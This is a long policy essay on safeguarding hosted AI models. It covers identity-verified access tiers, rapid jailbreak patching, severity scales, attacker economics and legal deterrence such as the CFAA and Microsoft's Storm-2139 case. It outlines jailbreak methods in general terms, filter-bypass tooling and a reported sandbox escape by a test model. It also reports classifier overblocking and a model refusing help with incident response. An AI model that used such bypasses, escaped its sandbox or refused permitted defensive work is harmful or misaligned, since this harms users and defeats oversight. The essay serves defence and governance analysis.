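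An attacker might also borrow someone's identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, and a live selfie makes it harder to use a stolen passport. But a real person could still pass the check for a fee and hand over the account. Borrowing a company is harder, because it would need a year of history, certified staff and a client willing to vouch for it. Still, organized buyers can get thousands of accounts past ordinary sign-up checks, as people have done to train rival models on Claude's answers.

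### Defenders on the wrong side of the check

Tight public safeguards are hardest on some of the people they are meant to protect. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes how Claude Code found a security flaw in their product and was then blocked while working on it. The engineer refused to hand over a passport or wait for approval, and finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. The engineer also points out that criminals don't apply for permission.

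Delay does more damage in an emergency. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test escaped its sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In a separate essay, Cisco Talos recounts that Hugging Face asked its usual hosted model to help investigate, but the model refused. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model, which delayed the response. Few companies could have switched on short notice. Cisco Talos calls this friction a "safety penalty" and advises security teams to keep a fallback model under their own control.

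The companies have responded mainly by giving more people access. When Mythos was limited to about 200 organizations, Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks told Help Net Security, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, that such a small group "barely moves the needle" for the industry. Individuals can now apply for the Defense tier, and Anthropic aims to decide in two days. Both companies also sell tools that scan a customer's code, which let the customer benefit from a strong model without being able to direct it freely. These measures are reasonable for planned work but do little for a team that discovers a break-in at night and has never applied for access.

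People who have already passed verification can also lose access. After OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

How much of this burden is worth bearing depends on how much better the hosted models are than those anyone can download. If a free model is nearly as good, attackers lose little by using it, while honest users still have to go through the checks.

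### Who holds the passports, and who decides

TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's ID checks worried some users as soon as they appeared. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside firm, Persona, holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can look at them, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them. Persona may use them only to verify people and to improve fraud prevention. These promises limit how the passports are used, but the collection is still worth stealing. Bug hunters who work under a pseudonym must give up some anonymity or stay with the public model.

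Access control also gives a few companies the power to decide who gets an important tool. Shevlane anticipated this objection and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules that developers apply, as the law sets the drinking age that shops enforce. Shevlane also argued that giving everyone the technology wouldn't necessarily spread power more evenly, because many AI tools are most useful to those who already have authority, money or data. An employee, for example, can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss. A developer that controls access can at least deny a tool to a government that would use it for repression.

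According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company takes more care with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, and considers whether someone could force an applicant to share its access. For the most part, though, the companies still make the decisions themselves and owe applicants little explanation. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or reveal the checks behind it. The US government is the only public authority that takes part in decisions about the Specialized tier, so a European power company that wants that tier for its own red team needs a review in which its own government has no stated role.

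## Changing the system after release

Identity checks keep the least restricted models away from most attackers, but anyone can try to jailbreak the public ones. In the classic setting, the defender can't respond to a working attack, but the operator of a hosted model can. All requests pass through the operator's servers, so a better classifier can block an attack for every user at once, including people who have just bought the attack. A fix to ordinary software protects only the customers who install it.

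### From discovery to rollout

A patch for a jailbreak typically takes seven steps:

1. Someone discovers the jailbreak. It may be a paid tester, a government institute, a criminal, or the operator's own staff reading flagged traffic.
2. A report reaches people at the company who can act on it.
3. Staff reproduce the attack and judge how serious it is, which security teams call triage.
4. A language model turns the few known cases into many training examples, and the developer adds harmless requests that look similar.
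5. The developer retrains the classifier on both kinds.
6. Testers check that the new classifier stops the attack, still stops older ones and doesn't block too much ordinary work.
7. The operator installs it on every product and for every account that can reach the model.

An attack keeps working until the last step of the response is finished, so the slowest step matters most. A developer that can retrain a classifier in a day gains little if the report of the attack sat unread for a month. In June 2026, Anthropic was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

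### Learning from a single example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from one successful attack. They used six known jailbreak methods, which included writing the request in a cipher, filling the prompt with invented examples of the model complying, and gradually steering a long conversation towards a forbidden subject. For each method, they also prepared a variant that the defender never saw. For the cipher method, for example, the defender saw requests in a Caesar cipher or in numeric character codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code.

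The defender received as little as one successful example of each attack method. In a step Peng and colleagues call proliferation, a language model summarized the method and then wrote prompts in the same style for other harmful goals, making 1,000 attempts per method. They fed these prompts to five defences, which guarded three language models.

The best defence was to fine-tune the classifier that reads users' requests. After one example of each attack method, this cut the success rate of the observed attacks by 99.6% and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. A filter that searched for text patterns also did well against the observed attacks, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the variants than the classifier's did. With the full set of generated jailbreaks in the training data, about 1.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12% when the team only repeated the one observed jailbreak.

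After retraining, the classifier refused harmless requests hardly more often than before. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection. The increase could be larger on real traffic.

The experiment covers only the middle of the patch cycle. It assumed that someone would recognize a successful jailbreak and report it, and it fixed the variants in advance, so no attacker studied the retrained classifier and designed a new attack for it. Attackers can also retry. If a variant used to work half the time, a 93.6% cut lowers its success rate to 3.2%, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 96% chance of at least one success. The patch gives the operator more time and gives its monitors many more failed attempts to notice.

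Developers now use the same idea in their ordinary work. Mrinank Sharma, who co-wrote the paper, was also the first author of Anthropic's 2025 study of constitutional classifiers, which used similar machine-written examples. In June 2026, Anthropic had to respond to a specific attack on a live product while the US government watched.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using both models. The company switched both off for everyone and left its other models running.

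The government published little of its reasoning. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives some of the background. Officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". It issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

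There is a serious case for acting on that information. Two months earlier, Anthropic had judged a model of this class too dangerous for general release, and the public version depended on its safeguards. An official can't tell from one demonstration how far a bypass of those safeguards reaches. If it reaches far, each day of waiting exposes hospitals and power companies to better-equipped attackers. The company can switch the model off and restore it if the bypass turns out to be minor, whereas a developer that has published its weights can't switch its model off.

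In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, that other public models could find them without a bypass, and that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so recalling a product over one of them would set a standard that halted essentially all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

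Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models later supported its view of the severity. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, was among those that reproduced Amazon's results, so withdrawing Fable 5 could not have kept this ability from attackers. Anthropic had said on the first evening that other models could do the same, and anyone with access to them could have checked, but the government had no settled procedure for checking. CNAS recommends one in which officials reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on models across the industry, and only then choose a response, from an ordinary patch to cutting off public access.

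Anthropic's patch was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the rare answer that gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for variants, which Peng and colleagues found harder to stop. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after almost three weeks offline.

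The patch made the model less convenient for users. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reported. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, had predicted something like this. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Moussouris argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and a developer can't remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing software. The rise in false positives suggests that Moussouris was right. It also means that the patch hindered defenders while blocking something of little use to attackers, though this may have been necessary to make the model available again.

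### Loosening the safeguards in August

Updates can also make a system more permissive. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with strict safeguards, it said it would refine them later. The safeguards blocked almost every biology request. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the overblocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

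Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the correction, which took several weeks. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then created new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests and professional research that could serve a weapons project. In the company's tests, the update cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted.

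A developer that can't revise its safeguards after release has to choose permanently between a model that is too restricted and risking one that is too permissive. The developer of a hosted model can start with a wide safety margin, when it knows least about how people will attack, and narrow it later. Anthropic says the alternative to doing this with Fable 5 was to delay the release by weeks or months.

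### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

In June, the government and Anthropic had no common measure of how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- For how many different targets and kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
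- How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The sum determines a level from 0 to 4 on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the answer to the first question is that attackers gain nothing, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Staff may not lower the final level, but they may raise it, for example when no quick patch exists or when a single output is dangerous on its own.

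A jailbreak's level on the scale can fall without any patch as other models gain the same abilities, because the scale measures what the jailbreak adds to the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

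Other scales use different criteria. CNAS would also consider whether the technique works only in a single exchange or throughout an AI agent's long task. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, gives up to four of its ten points for the share of tested companies and models that the attack affects. A trick that works on every chatbot but yields only common knowledge would get all four points, but only level 0 on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic's scale suits a government deciding whether to intervene because it measures what new abilities attackers gain, while 0DIN's is a better guide to how many companies need to fix something.

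### How long a jailbreak pays

A fast patch can make a jailbreak unprofitable even when it can't prevent one. Let v be what the jailbreak earns the attacker per day, T the number of days until the operator patches it, and C the cost of finding it. Then

attacker's return = v · T − C,

and the attacker breaks even after C/v days.

A hypothetical criminal group would earn $2,000 a day from a jailbroken model. CNAS reports that the UK's AISI took hours to jailbreak Fable 5 in single exchanges and days to extend the attack to an agent's longer tasks, which is a guide to how long the group might need. If the group pays two specialists $1,000 a day each for five days and spends $20,000 on accounts that the operator bans along the way, the jailbreak costs $30,000. The group breaks even after using it for 15 days.

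| Days until the patch | Income | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10,000 | −$20,000 |
| 15 | $30,000 | $0 |
| 30 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| 90 | $180,000 | $150,000 |

Halving the time it takes to patch a jailbreak does as much to make the attack unprofitable as doubling the cost of finding it, so an operator with mediocre classifiers can partly make up for them by patching quickly. Bans also help, because a group stops earning money from the jailbreak when it loses access, even if the jailbreak still works for others.

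The quality of the patch matters as much as its speed. If the operator patches after ten days, the group has lost $10,000. But if the patch is so narrow that $3,000 of extra work gets around it, and the new version lasts another ten days, the group makes a net $17,000 in the second round and is $7,000 ahead overall. A patch that also covers close variants, like those in the Rapid Response experiment, might force the group to start again and spend another $30,000.

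Attackers also influence T. A group that sells its jailbreak widely earns more per day than one that uses it sparingly, but a copy is more likely to reach the operator, so the group may lose the jailbreak sooner. The formula also describes attackers who want money, so it is little help in understanding a state agency that needs to get into one network, or a terrorist.

### What frequent updates might do

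An operator can shorten T even for a jailbreak that nobody has reported, because a routine update may happen to break it. In an analogous study of malware, *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) built malware that adapts to its surroundings and let it compete with a detector over four generations on an isolated network. When the detector first looked for unusual behaviour instead of matching a blacklist, it killed all nine variants of the malware. By the fourth generation, one variant survived all three of its runs, finished its tasks and escaped detection in six patrols.

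The malware learned slowly because each ten-minute round revealed little more than whether a variant had survived, while the defender could train at leisure on hundreds of thousands of recorded events. Luo argues that each new detector makes some of what the attacker has learned useless, so frequent small updates hurt attackers even when each barely improves detection.

This argument rests on the burdens each side faces, and no experiment compared fast and slow schedules. It comes from a single author's laboratory work with malware built for the purpose. Unlike Luo's malware, jailbreakers can also practise on other models where failure has no consequences. The closest evidence from language models is suggestive at best. In Anthropic's public test of February 2025, an update on day five might have sent the four people who later beat every level back to the start, but nobody tried this.

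Luo's data do support updates for another reason. A detector trained on one day's harmless events from a public collection of network activity raised no false alarms on other events from the same period. About a week later, its false positive rate on unaffected machines was between 5% and 24%, because ordinary activity had changed. Chatbot users change their habits too, so a classifier that nobody retrains may block more harmless requests over time, even if attackers' methods stay the same.

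### Patches that leave the next attack open

A patch removes one technique, but a model may have many weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Patching these one at a time would take many rounds, and each round can add false positives. Twenty patches that each block one in 2,000 harmless requests would together block up to 1% of them. Operators can avoid some of this by training on whole families of attacks and by removing old rules when a better classifier makes them unnecessary.

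Some reported techniques appear to survive for months. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a researcher's account of reporting two Claude jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked the reports as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the researcher retried one of the jailbreaks, called Inception, and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher also says the company didn't answer further messages. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish whether Anthropic's fix never worked or a later change undid it. A company can guard against both by keeping every reported attack and running it against each new version.

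Results elsewhere are mixed. Unit 42, a security research team, found that one formerly effective attack method now succeeds less often, but that one product was still vulnerable to a known trick for leaking training data.

Even a good patch works only where the operator installs it. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, reports that the filters against biological weapons were off for eleven months on platforms that Anthropic's contractors used. Anthropic disclosed this in its own risk report. Sometimes an operator leaves a gap on purpose. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic closed a well-known way of extracting the model's reasoning to train rival models, but at first only for new API accounts, to avoid breaking existing customers' software. Existing account holders could keep using the method until the next model. An operator can therefore choose to patch the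 system for every user at once, but doing so can disrupt honest customers.

### Reports that arrive late or never

An operator can't start patching a jailbreak until it knows about it, and outsiders often have trouble reporting one. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automatic reply, although the email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

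The bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks accept only approved participants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to reveal even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. Some secrecy makes sense because publishing a working jailbreak before it is patched would give it to attackers. But the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, lists the Inception jailbreak as affecting ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek with almost the same wording. If it's unclear whether testers may warn the other companies, one company may patch a jailbreak that still works on the others' models.

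Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids much of this. Anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. But it pays nothing, so a skilled finder who wants money still has a reason to sell elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the company opened it because of the pressure over Fable 5, and they want the same terms for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons.

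They also propose an independent clearing house that would grade each report, alert all affected companies and governments at once, and give the companies a limited time to fix the problem before publication. Developers now grade most reports themselves and have an interest in rating them minor. The clearing house would also publish how long each company takes to fix a jailbreak, so outsiders would no longer have to guess T. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released a tool that sends reports on AI systems to CERT/CC, though it can speed up repairs only if the developers respond.

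### Harm before the patch

Attackers may already have what they want by the time a patch arrives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models so they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic's bans came too late for some victims.

Peng and colleagues say that rapid response suits misuse in which each failure does little damage and the attacker needs the jailbroken model for a long time, as a fraud gang might. Patching also helps if people first try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, because the operator may notice before anyone uses it for something worse. Patching does little against someone who already has a working jailbreak and needs only a few dangerous answers. In the payback formula, that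 attacker gets all the value on the first day, and the operator has to rely on the safeguards that were running when the request came in.

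## Legal deterrence

Patching a jailbreak or banning an account stops one attack, but the attacker loses only some time and money and can start again. Courts can impose much heavier penalties, including prison, so attackers who expect to end up in court have a reason not to try.

### When a threat is enough

In the simplest model, a rational attacker gives up if

p · L > G,

where p is the probability of punishment, L is what the attacker would lose and G is what they expect to gain. The threat therefore works only if p is higher than G/L. What counts is the probability the attacker believes in, which may be far from the true one.

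Three invented attackers show how much the required probability varies. A hobbyist gets $50 worth of fun from jailbreaking a chatbot and would lose $5,000 in legal fees if sued. A group of three fraudsters shares $150,000, the return in the earlier example on a jailbreak that lasts 90 days. What each fraudster could lose can be estimated from a real hacking case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026) reports a sentence of 70 months in prison and $294,978 in restitution. If a fraudster would pay $5,000 to avoid each month in prison, the total loss, including restitution, is about $645,000. A state-backed group steals information worth $10 million to its government, which would lose perhaps $1 million if a foreign court exposed the operation.

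| Attacker | Gain | Loss if punished | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $50 | $5,000 | above 1% |
| Each of three fraudsters | $50,000 | $645,000 | above 8% |
| State-backed group | $10 million | $1 million | no probability is high enough |

If the police catch one such fraudster in 50, the expected loss is $12,900, about a quarter of the gain. Hobbyists need the least deterring, but few companies would sue one, so the real probability of being sued may be well below 1%. Hobbyists can also do serious damage. Kashif (2026) reported in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* that an amateur used AI agents to compromise more than a dozen businesses.

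Fraudsters already risk prison for the fraud itself, so legal risk deters them from using a hosted model only to the extent that the model adds to that risk. If the operator's records raised the chance of conviction from 2% to 5%, the expected loss would rise by about $19,000. A rational fraudster would then use the hosted model only if it earned them at least that much more than a model running on their own computer.

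### From contract to prison

The mildest legal deterrent is the contract. Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service must provide accurate names and contact details and agree not to work around technical limitations. Someone who jailbreaks a model there has probably broken that agreement, and the operator can close the account or sue. But a lawsuit over a single jailbreak would rarely cover the legal fees, because the operator would struggle to show it had lost much.

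Civil suits are more useful against organized abuse. A court can award damages, let the operator seize a website, and require other companies to hand over records that may identify the attackers. In the United States, the main law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows both private suits and prosecutions. A company can sue under it after losing at least $5,000 in a year, and investigating an attack can easily cost more than that.

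Only a prosecutor can seek a prison sentence, so an operator has to refer the case to the authorities, who may decline to prosecute. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the export-control order that suspended Fable 5 ten days later applied only to Anthropic, not to the people who had found the jailbreak.

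### Why breaking the terms is not automatically a crime

The CFAA covers people who access a computer without authorization and people who "exceed" the access they have. For more than two decades, US lawyers argued over whether someone exceeds their access merely by using a computer for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Van Buren v. United States*, the case of a police officer who had used his valid login to search a police database for personal profit, although he knew his department allowed searches only for law enforcement.

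Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) reports that the Court ruled for Van Buren on 3 June 2021 by six votes to three. In the majority's view, people exceed their access when they obtain information from files, databases or other parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his motive did not make the search a crime under the CFAA. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Barrett calling this test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry".

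The government had wanted a broader reading. The Congressional Research Service explains that this reading would have made criminal liability depend on a wide range of private rules, including websites' terms of service. Many people who break such rules would then have been committing a federal crime.

Someone who jailbreaks a model through their own paid account resembles Van Buren, since they have permission to use the service but use it for a forbidden purpose. An operator could reply that a safety classifier is a gate and that the jailbreak bypassed it. However, the Court was discussing information stored in particular places, whereas a chatbot's answer does not exist until the model generates it. The Court also left open whether a contract can create a gate or only a technical barrier can. The digital-rights group EFF reads the opinion as a sign that cleverly drafted terms will not easily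 create one.

The Van Buren ruling doesn't protect someone who logs in with a stolen password, which *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* calls the paradigmatic case of access without authorization. A banned user who returns under a false name is probably also in a weaker legal position than Van Buren was, because the operator has withdrawn its permission. Anyone who uses a jailbroken model to break into a bank's computers commits a crime against the bank, even if the jailbreak itself is legal.

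### Microsoft and Storm-2139

The best-documented lawsuit against people who bypassed a model's safeguards involves both stolen access and jailbreaking. In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using API keys stolen from several of its corporate customers to produce forbidden images with DALL-E, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft hosts on Azure. Microsoft calls the group behind the thefts Storm-2139.

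Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a program, written by the group's developers, that gave users a simple page for requesting images. The program sent each request through an intermediary server, which attached a stolen key so that the request appeared to come from a paying customer. It also tried to stop Azure from rewriting suspicious prompts, and it told users when the content filter had rejected one, which helped them learn what would get through. Others in the group adapted the tools and sold access to them. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

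Microsoft cut off the stolen keys in September 2024 and sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court that December. A judge allowed it to seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) recounts that after the filings became public in January 2025, members speculated about who the defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others posted the lawyers' photographs and personal details online.

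On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified someone in Illinois, but dropped its civil claims against that person to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. It kept a Florida suspect's identity secret for a similar reason. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

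Microsoft's legal claims follow the distinction made in *Van Buren*. Its CFAA claim rests on the stolen keys. Its claims over the bypassed filters rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Microsoft argues that its filtering software is such a work and that the defendants got around the measures protecting it. On each of two copyright claims, it asks for $200 to $2,500 per violation for at least 2,500 violations, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

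If courts accepted this argument, each bypass would carry a financial penalty, even for someone using their own account. A hundred bypasses could cost $20,000 to $250,000. But the judge approved the seizure before the defendants could respond, so the order is weak evidence that the argument would succeed in a contested case.

The public outcome so far is modest. As of December 2025, the only news coverage on Law360's case page for *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) concerned the seizure. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases that runs to June 2026, mentions no arrest or judgment in this one. In another case, the list reports that Microsoft seized the websites of a group selling phishing kits in November 2024, and that an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison in February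 2026.

Microsoft says the reaction of Storm-2139's members shows that its lawsuit was a powerful deterrent. Their quarrels suggest that some of them were frightened, but Microsoft gives no figures on whether they or anyone else abused AI services less afterwards. Other attackers have continued. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. This case doesn't show that the lawsuit deterred nobody, because there would be no record of people who gave up.

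### Charges and evidence

In cases publicly reported in 2025 and 2026, police and prosecutors have pursued people for what they did with the help of AI, and no prosecution appears to treat a jailbreak as the crime itself. In July 2026, Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old whom they accused of using ChatGPT to attack Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, according to The Tokyo Reporter's *Saitama boy, 15, used ChatGPT to hack Bandai anime streaming site* (2026). He is suspected of fraudulently cancelling about 46,800 subscriptions, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026). The Tokyo Reporter's *Tokyo teen accused of using ChatGPT in cyberattack* (2026) reports that days later, police arrested an 18-year-old over an attack, also allegedly carried out with ChatGPT, that compromised the data of 7.24 million users of an internet café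 chain.

In Ohio, a man pleaded guilty to cyberstalking former partners and producing obscene AI-generated material. The U.S. Department of Justice says he posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. Existing law already covered his conduct, so prosecutors did not need to prove that anyone had bypassed a safeguard.

These three cases show that people who use AI for crime can get caught, but they are not enough to estimate the probability p without knowing how many similar offenders escaped.

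An operator's records can help to prove such crimes. heise online's *Precedent* describes the first known US order requiring OpenAI to hand over a ChatGPT user's data and prompts. Investigators were looking into the administrator of a darknet site, who had told undercover agents about harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. Matching prompts in an OpenAI account would tie its owner to the anonymous administrator. However, Gizmodo reports that the government believed it had already identified the suspect from clues the suspect let slip in conversation. The records would therefore have served only to confirm that identification.

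Users may have little legal protection against such requests. The Law for Lawyers Today (2026) cites Judge Rakoff's New York ruling in *United States v. Heppner* as a warning that people who discuss legal matters with an AI tool can't assume the conversation is private.

Operators also have to keep the evidence until someone asks for it. Microsoft sued Storm-2139 almost five months after discovering the stolen keys. According to the complaint, Azure kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and kept none for customers allowed to turn off abuse monitoring. An operator that waited almost five months to save the relevant records could have lost them.

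### Where the law reaches too late or not at all

A prompt log identifies an account, but that account may belong to a victim. Storm-2139 used API keys stolen from companies, so Microsoft had to identify the culprits by other means. One member of the group's chat mocked a developer for leaking his name on two websites for programmers. More careful attackers can stay hidden. Legal Insurrection's *Hackers Reportedly 'Jailbroke' Anthropic's Chatbot, Stole Data From Mexico's Government* (2026) describes the theft of 150 gigabytes of data using Claude and ChatGPT. The attacker was still unknown in March 2026, about two months after the thefts ended.

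An identified attacker may live in a country where the police won't arrest them, though foreign suspects do sometimes end up in an American court. Tom's Hardware's *Russian hacker faces up to 20 years in prison* reports the extradition of a man accused of a phishing campaign that infected 80,000 computers. An agent working for a hostile government can avoid extradition by staying in their own country.

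Courts can still take away the equipment such groups use. In 2019 Microsoft sued Thallium, a hacking group that it says works for North Korea, and seized 50 of its web domains. No one appeared for the defense, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted a default judgment and a permanent injunction against the unnamed defendants in *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021). A court-appointed monitor lets Microsoft act quickly against new domains, so the judgment has some practical use even though nobody went to prison.

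Seizing infrastructure may hinder attackers more than the fear of prison does. In 2023 Microsoft took over the infrastructure of Storm-1152, a Vietnamese operation that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft says the takeover and better detection together cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. The accounts were not specifically for AI services, but an attacker who needs thousands of accounts for a jailbroken model depends on such suppliers, and having fewer of them should raise prices.

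Delay further weakens the threat of prison. The Egyptian sentences came 15 months after the seizure, while the criminal group in the earlier example breaks even after using its jailbreak for 15 days. Suppose a fraudster cares half as much about a loss for each year it is delayed. A sentence that comes after two years then matters a quarter as much as an immediate one, so the probability of punishment needed to deter the fraudster rises from about 8% to 31%.

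Legal deterrence hardly applies to the worst harms. A terrorist who expects to die in an attack has little reason to fear punishment, and no court could compensate the victims of a biological weapon. Referring a suspect to the police is still worthwhile, because an arrest can stop the plot before the attack if the operator notices the suspect early enough.

### The people who read the terms

Legal threats may deter honest researchers before they deter criminals. Someone who publishes a paper about a jailbreak under their own name is easy to identify. A 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $100,000 to defend has an expected cost of $1,000, and the researcher may gain only a publication from the work. Many researchers would also need a new account. It is hard to measure how much research this prevents, because researchers seldom report the projects they decided not to start.

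*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies commit not to sue people for good-faith research in the public interest, or close their accounts for it. The legal protection would apply only if the researchers followed established rules for disclosing security flaws. The proposal's most important condition was that companies should not decide at their "sole discretion" who had acted in good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's policies gave them that discretion at the time.

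*Van Buren* gives researchers in the United States some protection from prosecution if they use only their own accounts, but it doesn't protect them from bans or contract claims. Microsoft's copyright argument could also apply to them, because a researcher who tests a content filter has to get around it much as an abuser does. Ballard Spahr warns that the 2026 executive order creates legal risks even for companies that test AI agents, since an agent may break into a computer without permission.

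A safe harbour would judge people by their conduct, including whether they reported what they found and avoided harming others, so criminals could not qualify just by claiming to be researchers. The person who attacked the Mexican government got Claude's help by describing the work as a bug bounty, but keeping 150 gigabytes of government data would fail that test. The technical commitment is harder to keep because an operator often has to decide whether to close an account before it can know what the user will do with the results.

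Developers have since given outsiders some ways to report flaws, such as bug bounties and Anthropic's open reporting programme for Fable 5. These programmes protect people who work within them. It is unclear whether any leading developer has also promised not to sue or ban good-faith researchers who work outside its programme, with an independent party to settle disputes. Where a company's reporting programme excludes jailbreaks, researchers who study them can't count on even the protection that the programme gives its participants.

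## Attackers who obtain a copy or a substitute

An operator can watch users, ban them and patch the weaknesses they exploit only on its own servers. Someone who develops an attack on a copy or substitute leaves no failed attempts in the operator's logs, loses no accounts and has a target that never changes. The attacker might practise on an open-weight model, train an imitation on the hosted model's answers, or steal the weights.

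### Practising on another model

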